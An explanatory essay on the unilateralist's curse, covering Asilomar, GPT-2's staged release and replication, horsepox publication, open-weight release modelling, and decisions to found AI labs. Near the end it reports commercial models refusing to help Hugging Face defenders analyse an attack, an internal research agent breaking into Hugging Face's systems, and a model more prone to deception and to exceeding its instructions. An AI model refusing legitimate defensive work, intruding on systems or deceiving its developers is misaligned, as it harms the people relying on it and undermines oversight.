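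The voters were also a narrow group. Most participants were scientists who wanted the research to continue. Human genetic engineering and military uses were off the agenda, an omission Berg and Singer defend partly by citing a lack of time. Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss society's control of the technology, was not invited. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, argues that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, would have brought an understanding of that threat.

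The feared hazards never appeared. Berg and Singer wrote that twenty years and millions of experiments had produced no documented harm to public health, and that regulators had relaxed the rules as knowledge grew. *Scientific slop*, a recent paper on AI and research integrity, argues that Asilomar failed in substance and that most restrictions were abandoned because of competitive pressure. Growing knowledge and competitive pressure probably both contributed, but the safety record favours Berg and Singer's explanation, even though they had organised the conference.

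That record does not make the pause a mistake, because the scientists could not have known the outcome and most of them lost about seven months on a limited set of experiments. It also does not show that the process would have stopped something dangerous. Grace thinks it is unclear whether the scientists would have halted a large part of their field over a moderate, uncertain risk.

Biologists are now having a similar discussion much earlier in a technology's development. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, and natural predators and human immune systems might be unable to deal with them. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Tokyo where speakers discussed a proposal that nobody create such organisms unless new data dispel the concerns. Few people have an experiment to give up yet, because mirror bacteria may be 10 to 30 years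 away.

### What consultation costs

Waiting harms people when the act would have done good. At a 1973 meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would slow cancer research, and that even five or ten deaths among researchers might be acceptable given the lives the research could save. The argument is uncomfortable, but a group that considers only the harm from acting will wait too long.

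Discussion can also spread the danger. If someone consults five people about a secret and each has a 3% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 14%. Consulting them may also give the idea to someone who is able to act on it and had never thought of it. It is safer to describe the general kind of risk first and share details only with people who need them.

A group can be confidently wrong when its members share an error. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) gives an example with 3,000 voters, each only slightly more likely than not to be right. If they judge independently, the majority is right 99.7% of the time. If they do not, the figure can fall to 52.5%, below a single expert's 73.1%.

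Whoever convenes a group can shape its answer by choosing the members, the agenda and the wording, as the Asilomar organisers did. Even a fair process can do harm if it helps the wrong people cooperate. In their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by walking out. Society is better off if the bosses find it hard to act together. People can also use a demand for consultation to silence critics, an accusation covered in a later section.

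Consultation easily turns into a veto. If all five actors in the model must agree before anyone acts, the group achieves only 53% of the possible gain, the same as when anyone can act alone, because the benefit lost from blocking good acts equals the harm prevented by blocking bad ones. Unless the possible losses are much larger than the gains, a majority should decide, and a lone objector should have the right to be heard and to get a reply.

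### Bargaining over different plans

A vote on a single proposal misses the chance of a compromise. Suppose one of two researchers values publishing a result in full at +2 and publishing it without the dangerous details at +1.5. The other puts the values at −4 and −2. If they do not talk, the optimist publishes everything. The sceptic would much prefer the version without those details, and could offer something, such as help with defensive research, to make up for the optimist's small loss.

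The bargain is better than full publication, but it does not remove the curse. Their estimates average −1 for the full paper and −0.25 for the shorter one, so by their combined judgment they should publish neither. The optimist gets a favourable deal because they would otherwise act alone.

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo study bargaining between people who share goals but disagree about how to reach them, as in the debate over whether capital punishment deters murder. They find that bargaining responds too little to new information, compared with a procedure for using the data that experts agree on beforehand. The two researchers could decide now, before either knows which side the test will favour, which test would settle the matter and what each result would lead them to do.

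### Steps to take before acting alone

Sandberg recommended, in order, a joint decision, a calculated threshold, a randomly chosen decider and deference to a real or imagined consensus. He admitted that he disliked where this led, since he would rather be "striking out gloriously individually". Adding institutions and the costs above gives a fuller order for someone who thinks an act is worthwhile and could do it without permission:

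1. Write down your estimate, your reasons and what would change your mind before you hear anyone else's view.
2. Look for a law, regulator or professional body that already has the authority to decide. Use it unless you have specific grounds to think it biased or unable to act in time.
3. Find out who else could have acted, and ask one or two of them why they have not. Choose people likely to disagree with you, and leave out any details that would be dangerous in themselves.
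4. Ask a wider group for private estimates before any discussion, then share evidence. Include people who gave up the work because they thought it too risky.
5. If you still disagree, look for a smaller or reversible version of the act that the others would accept.
6. If none exists, agree on a voting rule, an electorate and a deadline before anyone knows the result, and then accept it.
7. If you cannot reach the others, use a higher threshold, as the section on other people's inaction explains. If a convention already names one decider, leave the choice to that person.
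8. If waiting would itself cause serious harm, set the shortest deadline that still allows one informed person to object, and record why you could not wait longer.

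## Publishing dangerous AI research and releasing models

Publication fits the model of the unilateralist's curse more closely than lab founding, advocacy or whistleblowing does. Several groups often work on the same problem, any of them can put a paper, a program or a model's weights online, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The consequences are also much the same whichever group publishes. A company that lets people use a model only through its own servers keeps more control, because it can watch for misuse and shut off access.

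In a 2011 paper, Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from the spread of true information, and he distinguishes several kinds. Detailed data, such as a blueprint, can be dangerous, as can a general idea without the details, or publicity that draws people toward something they would have overlooked. A lab that announces a model too dangerous to release withholds the data, but it spreads the idea that such a model is possible and draws a great deal of attention to it.

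### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could write a page of coherent prose on almost any common subject, though it often took a few tries. OpenAI worried in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

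OpenAI did not expect this to work for long, because it acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, while the field discussed what to do. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the gaps between versions gave people time to study the risks and benefits of each size before the next came out.

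Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that academics in the field reacted mostly negatively to the decision, with critics claiming that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The digital rights group EFF thought that OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and objected to hints of danger without supporting evidence.

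Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, gives two reasons for the hostility. First, progress in AI usually comes in small steps spread over many papers, so it is hard to say which step is the dangerous one. Second, a lab that calls its model dangerously new seems to be claiming credit for a breakthrough, and university researchers already thought company labs got too much credit.

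### Connor Leahy's replica

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, spent about 200 hours rebuilding GPT-2. Google gave him free time on its specialised chips, which he estimated was worth about $43,000. In June 2019 he wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish the full-size model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He told Shevlane that he had thought OpenAI was a big organisation hoarding information out of greed, and that the sense that GPT-2 was dangerous had made copying it more appealing.

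Leahy also emailed OpenAI, and the next day he had a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and some of the researchers who had built the model. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published. Leahy took them more seriously after that but still leaned toward releasing.

Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build highly advanced AI safely. Shlegeris did not think that releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm. He was worried about far more powerful future systems, whose developers would need time to check them without being mocked or overtaken. He saw OpenAI's caution as an early step toward a norm that would give them that time. Leahy changed his mind. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm. According to his list of posts, he announced on 13 June that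 he would hold the model back, a week after he had published his case for releasing it.

His replica turned out to be poor. Leahy's *Addendum* compares it with OpenAI's model on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On one standard test his scored 43.8 and OpenAI's 18.7, and he doubted that his was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released. He believed he knew how to fix it but decided not to try. He also kept the model private, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one and because publishing it would undercut his argument.

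Leahy avoided the curse in roughly the way Bostrom and colleagues recommend. He stated his reasons and set a release date, which gave people who disagreed a chance to contact him. He decided against release because it would help set a rule that anyone with a copy of a withheld model publishes it if they personally think it harmless. Clark's evidence about this particular model had not settled the matter for him.

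### The groups that kept quiet and the students who did not

Other groups had the same opportunity. In August 2019, OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had yet released a full-size model.

Their restraint was weak evidence that the model was dangerous. Shevlane found that Hugging Face, a company that supports open AI software, held back because it had borrowed so much from OpenAI and expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news but followed OpenAI's lead out of respect. Someone at OpenAI told Shevlane that the chipmaker NVIDIA was avoiding bad publicity. Rowan Zellers led a team that built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. He was not worried about publishing the largest version but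 delayed it to avoid upsetting colleagues. Anyone who inferred danger from these groups' inaction, counting each as a separate judgment against release, would have been badly misled.

In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a model the size of the full GPT-2 online. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that training it cost about $50,000 and that neither student had worked on language models before. They argued that because so many others could do the same, withholding the model would not keep it from people who meant harm. They also argued that such models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text. They had emailed OpenAI's researchers with technical questions and received no answer, and they did not discuss their plan to publish with its policy team.

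Google had also given the students free computing. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to publish work that ran on its chips, and that its staff asked the pair to release the model quietly after Leahy had attracted attention. The curse does not explain Google's part, because a company that sells computing gains when people train large models on its machines, whatever it thinks of the risks.

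In September, researchers at Salesforce released a model that was slightly larger than OpenAI's and easier to steer, arguing that voluntary moratoriums by scientists were inadequate for governing misuse. OpenAI published its full model on 5 November, 264 days after announcing it. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the previous, smaller version (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72). An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

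### How the fears look now

Five years after the episode, Clark (2024), who had since left OpenAI for Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly later, with much better models, and with less serious effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use of language models up to then was one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of poor-quality content to make money. He concluded that forecasters of AI risk are often right about what will happen but poor at judging when it will happen and how bad it will be.

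The Brown students therefore did little or no harm, and OpenAI probably overrated the stakes more than any other group in 2019. The episode still shows how the curse works. More than five groups held back for months, and two students ended the restraint on their own judgment. The same sequence would also have made a more dangerous model public.

Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 backfired, and that fewer people would have copied it if OpenAI had published it, because they would have had nothing to prove. Leahy's account of his motives supports this. But Shevlane reports that over the following year Google and Microsoft quietly decided not to publish various language models because of the risks, and that Facebook did the same with a poker-playing system whose release could have helped people cheat online. Company labs could do this because their managers can stop a researcher from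 publishing, which university departments seldom can. OpenAI's example probably made the large companies more careful and some outsiders more determined to copy its model, and the outsiders matter more when anyone can copy a model.

### Horsepox and the journals

Biologists had a similar argument a year before GPT-2. In 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta used synthetic DNA to make horsepox, an extinct virus related to smallpox. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), the pharmaceutical company Tonix paid for the work, and the long-term hope was a safer smallpox vaccine. *PLOS One* published the study in January 2018. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) condemned the publication as a step toward the return of smallpox.

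Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse, with one scientist in a hundred pursuing research that should not be done. Even if each of 100 scientists independently has only a 1% chance of wrongly thinking such research worthwhile, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

It is less clear that the research was a mistake. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded that making such viruses was technically hard and would remain so after publication, which limits who could misuse the work. Tonix had a commercial interest in a vaccine, while everyone would share the risk, so the decision may have resulted as much from a negative externality as from an honest overestimate of the research's value.

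The objections soon faded. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, wrote that nobody seemed to notice. People who had held back from such work may have seen less reason to keep holding back once somebody else had done it.

Journals can stop a paper after the research is done. In 2003, the editors of *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* were among those who signed a screening agreement, the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*. Its central provision, quoted by Sturloni, is that if an editor concludes that "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits", the authors should change the paper or the journal should reject it. The editors also promised to publish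 enough detail for others to reproduce results, as Hagmann reported in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*. These commitments conflict in the hardest cases, because the details that let a laboratory check a result can also help others misuse it.

Screening can also recreate the curse among journals. If ten journals would each reject a dangerous paper 90% of the time, an author who tries them all has a 65% chance of finding one that accepts it. Journals could reduce that chance by confidentially telling each other which papers they have rejected and why. Screening is even weaker in AI, where researchers often post papers online while a conference is still reviewing them.

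### What withholding buys

If others can release the same thing, withholding it usually buys time and nothing more. Suppose one group keeps a model private, and ten other groups could each release an equivalent with a 5% chance per month. The chance that none of them does so in a given month is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. With n other groups and a monthly chance p for each, the average wait is:

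expected delay in months = 1 / [−n × ln(1 − p)]

For ten groups this is about two months, with an even chance that the wait will be less than six weeks. The table shows how the delay changes with the number of groups.

| Other groups able to release | Expected delay | Chance of at least three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 months | 86% |
| 2 | 10 months | 74% |
| 5 | 4 months | 46% |
| 10 | 2 months | 21% |
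| 20 | 1 month | 5% |

Persuading one more group to hold back adds more delay when fewer groups could release. Winning over one group adds about a week if ten others could release, and almost ten months if only two could. Leahy's decision alone could not have given OpenAI much time, since so many others were able to do what he had done.

The Brown students published 189 days after OpenAI's announcement. Shevlane puts the effective delay at four to seven months, because similar models and the code to train them were appearing throughout that period. If five groups could have released a copy from the start, and each had about a 3% chance of doing so per month, a six-month delay would be typical. One case is not enough to establish such a rate, but it suggests the 5% in the example is plausible.

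The formula leaves out three things:

- The groups may not act independently. A new piece of free software or an offer of free computing can make several of them ready at once.
- The monthly chance tends to rise as costs fall. Clark estimated that a model like GPT-2, which cost perhaps $50,000 to train in 2019, cost about $250 in 2024, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put it at around $20.
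- The announcement can itself create competitors. If it raised the number of groups from five to ten, it would cut the expected delay from four months to two.

Uncertainty about the monthly chance has the opposite effect. If the chance is the same for all ten groups and equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the expected delay is about five and a half months. If it turns out to be 9%, though, the delay averages only about one month.

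Clark concludes from the fall in costs that nobody can control a technology that becomes a hundred times cheaper in five years. That is a good argument against trying to suppress a model forever, but not against delaying its release by a few months if somebody uses the time to prepare.

The students' main argument was about replaceability, the chance that someone else would soon have done the same thing anyway. Replaceability lowers the stakes of a release but cannot make a harmful one good. If another group would publish in two months, publishing today brings both the harm and the benefit forward by two months, which is still a net loss if the harm is larger. The argument works only if the first release has some benefit that the later one would lack, such as a detection tool published alongside the model.

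Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, go further and advise researchers to ignore the chance that other researchers will publish the same finding. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every group publishes because it expects the others to, the prediction comes true only because they all acted on it. Shevlane and Dafoe do count the chance that attackers will discover the same thing independently, because researchers cannot change that by agreeing to be careful.

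### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

Delaying publication does more good if defenders can use the time, and publication does less harm if it helps defenders more than it helps attackers. In 2019 many AI researchers assumed that publication would help defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe trace this assumption to computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find in software, usually after warning the company responsible. This makes sense there because attackers could often find the flaws themselves, programmers can usually repair them within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the repairs to millions of machines.

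Shevlane and Dafoe examine each step of this reasoning by asking whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. They ask the same two questions about defenders, and also how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how hard it would be to put in place. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in offices and apartment buildings. Defenders understood the weakness, but the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing details of how to enrich uranium would be worse, because knowing how to build a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

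Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to change, so the weaknesses involved are more like flaws in locks than flaws in software. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

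The usual reply is that machine-written text can be detected. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text written by the full GPT-2, but OpenAI thought a usable system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If a website checks a million posts, of which 1% are machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 genuine ones. More than four in five of the flagged posts will therefore be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be. Attackers can also train their models to evade a detector that anyone can download.

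Who gains from a publication also depends on what it contains. A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A scientific insight mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Working code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help those who could not afford the computing needed to train the model. Researchers can therefore often describe a danger and the defences against it while leaving out the parts that would help the least capable attackers.

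Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse, and they say the other benefits of open science could outweigh it. Openness also lets outsiders see what AI labs are doing. The comparison with locks doesn't fit every kind of AI, either. Some recent models can find flaws in software, and because companies can fix those flaws, these models may be much more useful for defense than a model that writes fake news.

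### A model of open-weight release

Commey models the same balance for open-weight releases, using three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as governments and organised criminals, can steal a withheld model, imitate it or use a foreign one. Casual attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include software maintainers, hospitals and small companies, many of whom have no other way to get a comparable model.

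Each group obtains a substitute for the withheld model after a random time. In Commey's baseline, this takes sophisticated attackers 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. The chance that a group still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is one divided by its average time. After a year, 61% of the sophisticated attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Releasing the model at the start would have given it to everyone, so withholding it leaves more of the defenders (50%) than of the attackers (39%) without the model or a substitute.

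But a release adds nearly 100 points for casual attackers if they have almost no other way to get such a model. The order of the other two groups can also reverse. If defenders would find a substitute in eight months and sophisticated attackers in five years, a release adds 82 points for the attackers and only 22 for the defenders.

Commey compares four policies:

1. The developer keeps the model on its own servers.
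2. Selected defenders get it first and everyone else later.
3. The developer releases the weights with safeguards that a skilled user could remove.
4. The developer releases them with minimal restrictions.

The second policy performs best in the baseline, narrowly ahead of the third. Commey also varies 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations. Releasing the weights with safeguards is best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, keeping the model on the developer's servers in 18%, and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 7%.

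Commey chose the inputs for illustration, so these percentages don't estimate how often each policy would be right. When he widens the input ranges, keeping the model on the developer's servers is best in 32% of combinations instead of 18%. The results that explain the rankings are more useful. Keeping the model on the servers is best in only 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse is least harmful and in 38% when it is most harmful. Safeguards can be worthwhile even though experts can remove them, because they stop people who lack the skill or patience to do so.

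A head start helps defenders only if they protect their systems before attackers are ready. Suppose defenders get the model a year early but take two years on average to protect their systems, while attackers find a substitute in three months on average. A typical defender then has an 11% chance of being protected in time. In the earlier example, in which ten groups could each release a model, defenders who needed a month on average would finish first 66% of the time, and those who needed a year would do so only 14% of the time.

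Commey models a single planner deciding what to do with one AI model. Other developers matter only because their releases give attackers and defenders a substitute. The curse arises through these releases, since each additional developer who might publish a comparable model shortens the delay that the others can achieve by holding back. Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, whereas a single open-weight release gives one to all of them on the same day.

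### Releases in 2026

Commey cites evidence that this time is getting shorter. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the leading open-weight models were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Developers of open-weight models also rarely wait between announcing a model and publishing it. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss were all released the day they were announced. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, 11 days after announcing it. Running the model as Moonshot recommends takes at least 64 specialised processors, which few small organisations have.

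A frontier lab can also decide model by model whether to publish the weights. Commey describes how OpenAI keeps its frontier models on its own servers, where it can monitor and update them, and publishes the weights of selected other models. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested versions it had retrained for misuse, since anyone who downloaded the weights could retrain them the same way.

The safeguards on models that stay on a company's servers can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model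 they ran themselves. Defenders may therefore urgently need a model that will handle dangerous material, and labs could meet much of that need by approving emergency responders in advance. Commey cautions that the incident does not show that publishing weights would have prevented the attack.

Defenders also have to act on what the models find. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse shared by government and industry, to check reports of software flaws found with the help of AI and pass them to the people who protect government systems and critical infrastructure. Commey notes that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank reports, but the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether a head start for defenders improves protection.

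## Founding a new AI lab

The unilateralist's curse may apply to founding an AI lab, although any harm would come more slowly than from putting a dangerous model online. A lab takes years to build, and its effects depend on how its founders, investors and rivals behave. Many teams could start one, and a team that cares about safety will do so only if it expects its lab to make AI development safer. The teams that go ahead are therefore the ones most hopeful about their own effect, and some of them have overestimated it. If this reasoning is right, people will found too many labs in the name of safety, and founders will on average overestimate the good their labs do.

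### Who could have founded a lab

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015, co-chaired by Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

Each of these teams had well-known researchers and access to very rich backers. Few others did, so the number able to start a serious competitor at any one time was probably closer to five than to fifty, which is still enough for the curse to matter. The number grows because labs train people who later start competitors. Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started in 2025, all came out of OpenAI.

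### What the founders expected

Musk later sued OpenAI over its shift away from its original mission, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The emails show that the founders compared themselves with Google and expected to do better. A jury rejected the $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict has no bearing on whether founding OpenAI was wise.

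Anthropic's founders made a more ambitious claim. Amodei writes that they expected to reduce the total risk from AI, including the risk from other companies' models, below what it would be if Anthropic did not exist. In what he calls a race to the top, Anthropic would publish safety techniques that rivals could adopt, and its good reputation would attract talented people whom rivals also wanted. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

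Safe Superintelligence announced that it would build only one product, a safe AI system far more capable than any human. It planned to advance its models' abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and said its business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. Musk announced a new lab, xAI, in July 2023, four months after signing an open letter that asked all labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

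Founders also have other motives. In 2017, OpenAI's leaders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Sutskever told Musk, on behalf of himself and co-founder Greg Brockman, that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over a very powerful AI. They worried about this even though all three wanted to prevent such a concentration of power. If a founder mainly wants control or money, a humbler estimate of the lab's benefits will not change the decision.

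Another lab may also do some good even if it is no more careful than the others. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published in November 2026, argues that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, even though leading also gives it more influence over its rivals' safety practices. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether one more lab is good on balance, and the curse is most harmful in close cases like this.

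### Does it matter who founds the lab?

A founder can reply that the model does not fit, because a lab's value depends on who runs it and their lab would be unusually good.

The reply weakens the argument, but how much depends on whether the labs' true values vary more than the teams' errors in estimating them. Suppose ten teams could each found a lab. The average lab would be worth −1 because it would intensify the race, but some teams would run a better lab than others. Each team estimates the value of its own lab, with an error that has a standard deviation of 1, as before. The table shows the average result for the team with the highest estimate.

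| Standard deviation of real differences between labs | What the most hopeful team expects | What its lab is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all labs are alike) | +0.54 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.72 | −0.66 |
| 1 | +1.18 | +0.09 |
| 2 | +2.44 | +1.75 |

If the real differences between teams are twice as large as the errors in their estimates, the most optimistic team is usually a good one and should probably go ahead. If the differences are half as large as the errors, that team's optimism comes mostly from error. In every row, the most optimistic team overestimates its prospects.

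Teams other than the most hopeful one may also go ahead. When the real differences in the labs' value and the errors in the teams' estimates are equally large, about 2.4 of the ten teams would found a lab on average, and only 45% of those labs would do more good than harm. The founders would expect an average value of +0.83, but the actual average would be −0.08.

So the founders' reply depends on how much labs differ, and competition may make them more alike than their founders intended. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. Benton thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei also writes that similar but less severe incidents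 have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

A race to the top would also make labs more alike, because rivals would copy the best practices, so a small difference between labs today could be a sign that a founder's plan had worked. To check whether it had, one would need to know whether rivals adopted a safety practice earlier than they otherwise would have, and whether the new lab's products made them release their own models sooner. Rivals' former employees could answer both questions better than the founder can.

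### The claim to be more careful

People find it hard to judge how careful they are, and founders have strong reasons to judge themselves favourably. They have usually just left an organisation they disagreed with, and they need to persuade investors and recruits that their lab will be different. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, describes a similar temptation in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He writes that he fell into "the trap of motivated reasoning" for years, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

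Bengio also says that each American company claims to be the only one that will deploy the most advanced AI morally. At most one of them can be right, and nobody can tell which, if any, by asking them.

Overconfidence of this kind is a separate error that adds to the curse. Suppose that in the example with equally large differences and errors, every team also overrates its own lab by 0.5. About 3.6 of the ten teams then go ahead, instead of 2.4, and the average value of their labs falls from −0.08 to −0.27.

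Founders also have to predict how their lab will behave years later, under pressures they have not yet faced and perhaps under other leaders. OpenAI's founders set up a non-profit and within two years were arguing over who would control a for-profit company. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with compatible values that came close to building human-level AI first. But OpenAI decides whether another project qualifies, and it is now competing hard with Anthropic. Amodei similarly writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely, which leaves the decision with people who have much to lose by stopping.

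A founder's claim to be more careful may still be true. The founder can make it more credible by writing down, before raising money, what would show that the lab was making things worse, and by giving outsiders the access and authority to check. The founder can also ask respected people who declined to join the lab what they expect of it, since they have judged this particular lab, unlike teams that only decided against founding their own.

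Founding a lab has one advantage over publication, which is that a new lab can do little damage in its first year, so its founders have time to discover that they were wrong. Stopping becomes harder as the lab acquires employees, customers and shareholders, so the best time for an outside check is early, before the lab becomes powerful.

### If we don't, someone else will

Altman's email contains another common argument for founding a lab, that someone else will build the technology anyway. If so, the new lab should be compared with the lab that would have existed instead.

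Let V be the value of the founder's lab compared with having no such lab, and A the value of the lab another team would otherwise have founded in its place. Let r be the probability that the other team would have done so. The founder's effect is then:

(1 − r) × V + r × (V − A) = V − rA

Suppose the founder's lab would be worth −1, because even a careful lab adds to the race, and that it would take the place of a careless lab worth −3. If r is the chance that the careless lab would otherwise appear, the effect of founding is 3r − 1. This is −0.4 if r is 20% and +0.8 if r is 60%, so founding does good only if r is above one third.

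Replaceability can also count against founding a good lab. If the founder's lab would be worth +1 and the alternative +3, founding does harm in expectation whenever r, the chance that the founder's lab takes the alternative's place, is above one in three.

The formula is easy to misuse because r is the probability that the new lab takes another's place, which may be much lower than the probability that a careless lab will exist. A founder might be 90% sure that someone will start a careless lab but have only a 20% chance of preventing it by starting first. The correct value of r is then 18%, which gives an effect of −0.46. Using 90% would give +1.7.

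History suggests that such replacement is rare. Google kept developing AI after Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, and OpenAI did the same after Amodei left to found Anthropic. A new lab may weaken its rivals by drawing away researchers and funding, and it may improve their behaviour in the way Amodei describes, but those effects are much harder to estimate than replacement.

Founders' errors about their own lab and about the competition also reinforce each other. A founder who rates the new lab at −1, the alternative at −3 and r at 40% would estimate an effect of +0.2. If the founder has overrated the new lab and underrated the alternative by half a point each, the true values are −1.5 and −2.5, and the effect is −0.5.

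If several teams reason this way, they can bring about what they fear. Imagine five equally careful teams, each of which would run a lab worth −1 and believes the other four are careless. Since the others' labs would also be worth −1, each founder's true effect is r − 1, which is never positive. If all five go ahead, the total is −5. Something similar happens inside existing labs. In a passage from *Time* that Bengio quotes, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described colleagues who accepted that the race was happening and concluded that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

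### Releasing a model when others hold back

Once several labs have comparable models, the unilateralist's curse applies again to each release decision, because the most optimistic lab can release its model alone. Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each lab would refuse to release it if it estimated the chance at above 1%. The labs' estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction. Each lab then has about a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the risk is acceptable. The chance that at least one lab does so is 42% with five labs and 66% with ten. If release required three of five labs to agree, the chance of a mistaken release would be about 1%.

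The five labs in this example agree on how much risk is acceptable. If their tolerance for risk also differed, the model would be more likely to be released, because the lab with the lowest estimate of danger might not be the one with the highest tolerance for it.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done badly on tests of alignment, or how well a system's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

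Only OpenAI could release that particular model, so the cancellation was not a unilateralist situation. But other labs could release an equally capable model, and they had reasons to. Jackson reports that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and thinks that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns and catch up. A lab that releases a model for that reason is racing rather than misjudging the danger. Still, commercial pressure and the curse both make release more likely, and a lab that stands to gain from a release will find it easier to believe the release is safe.

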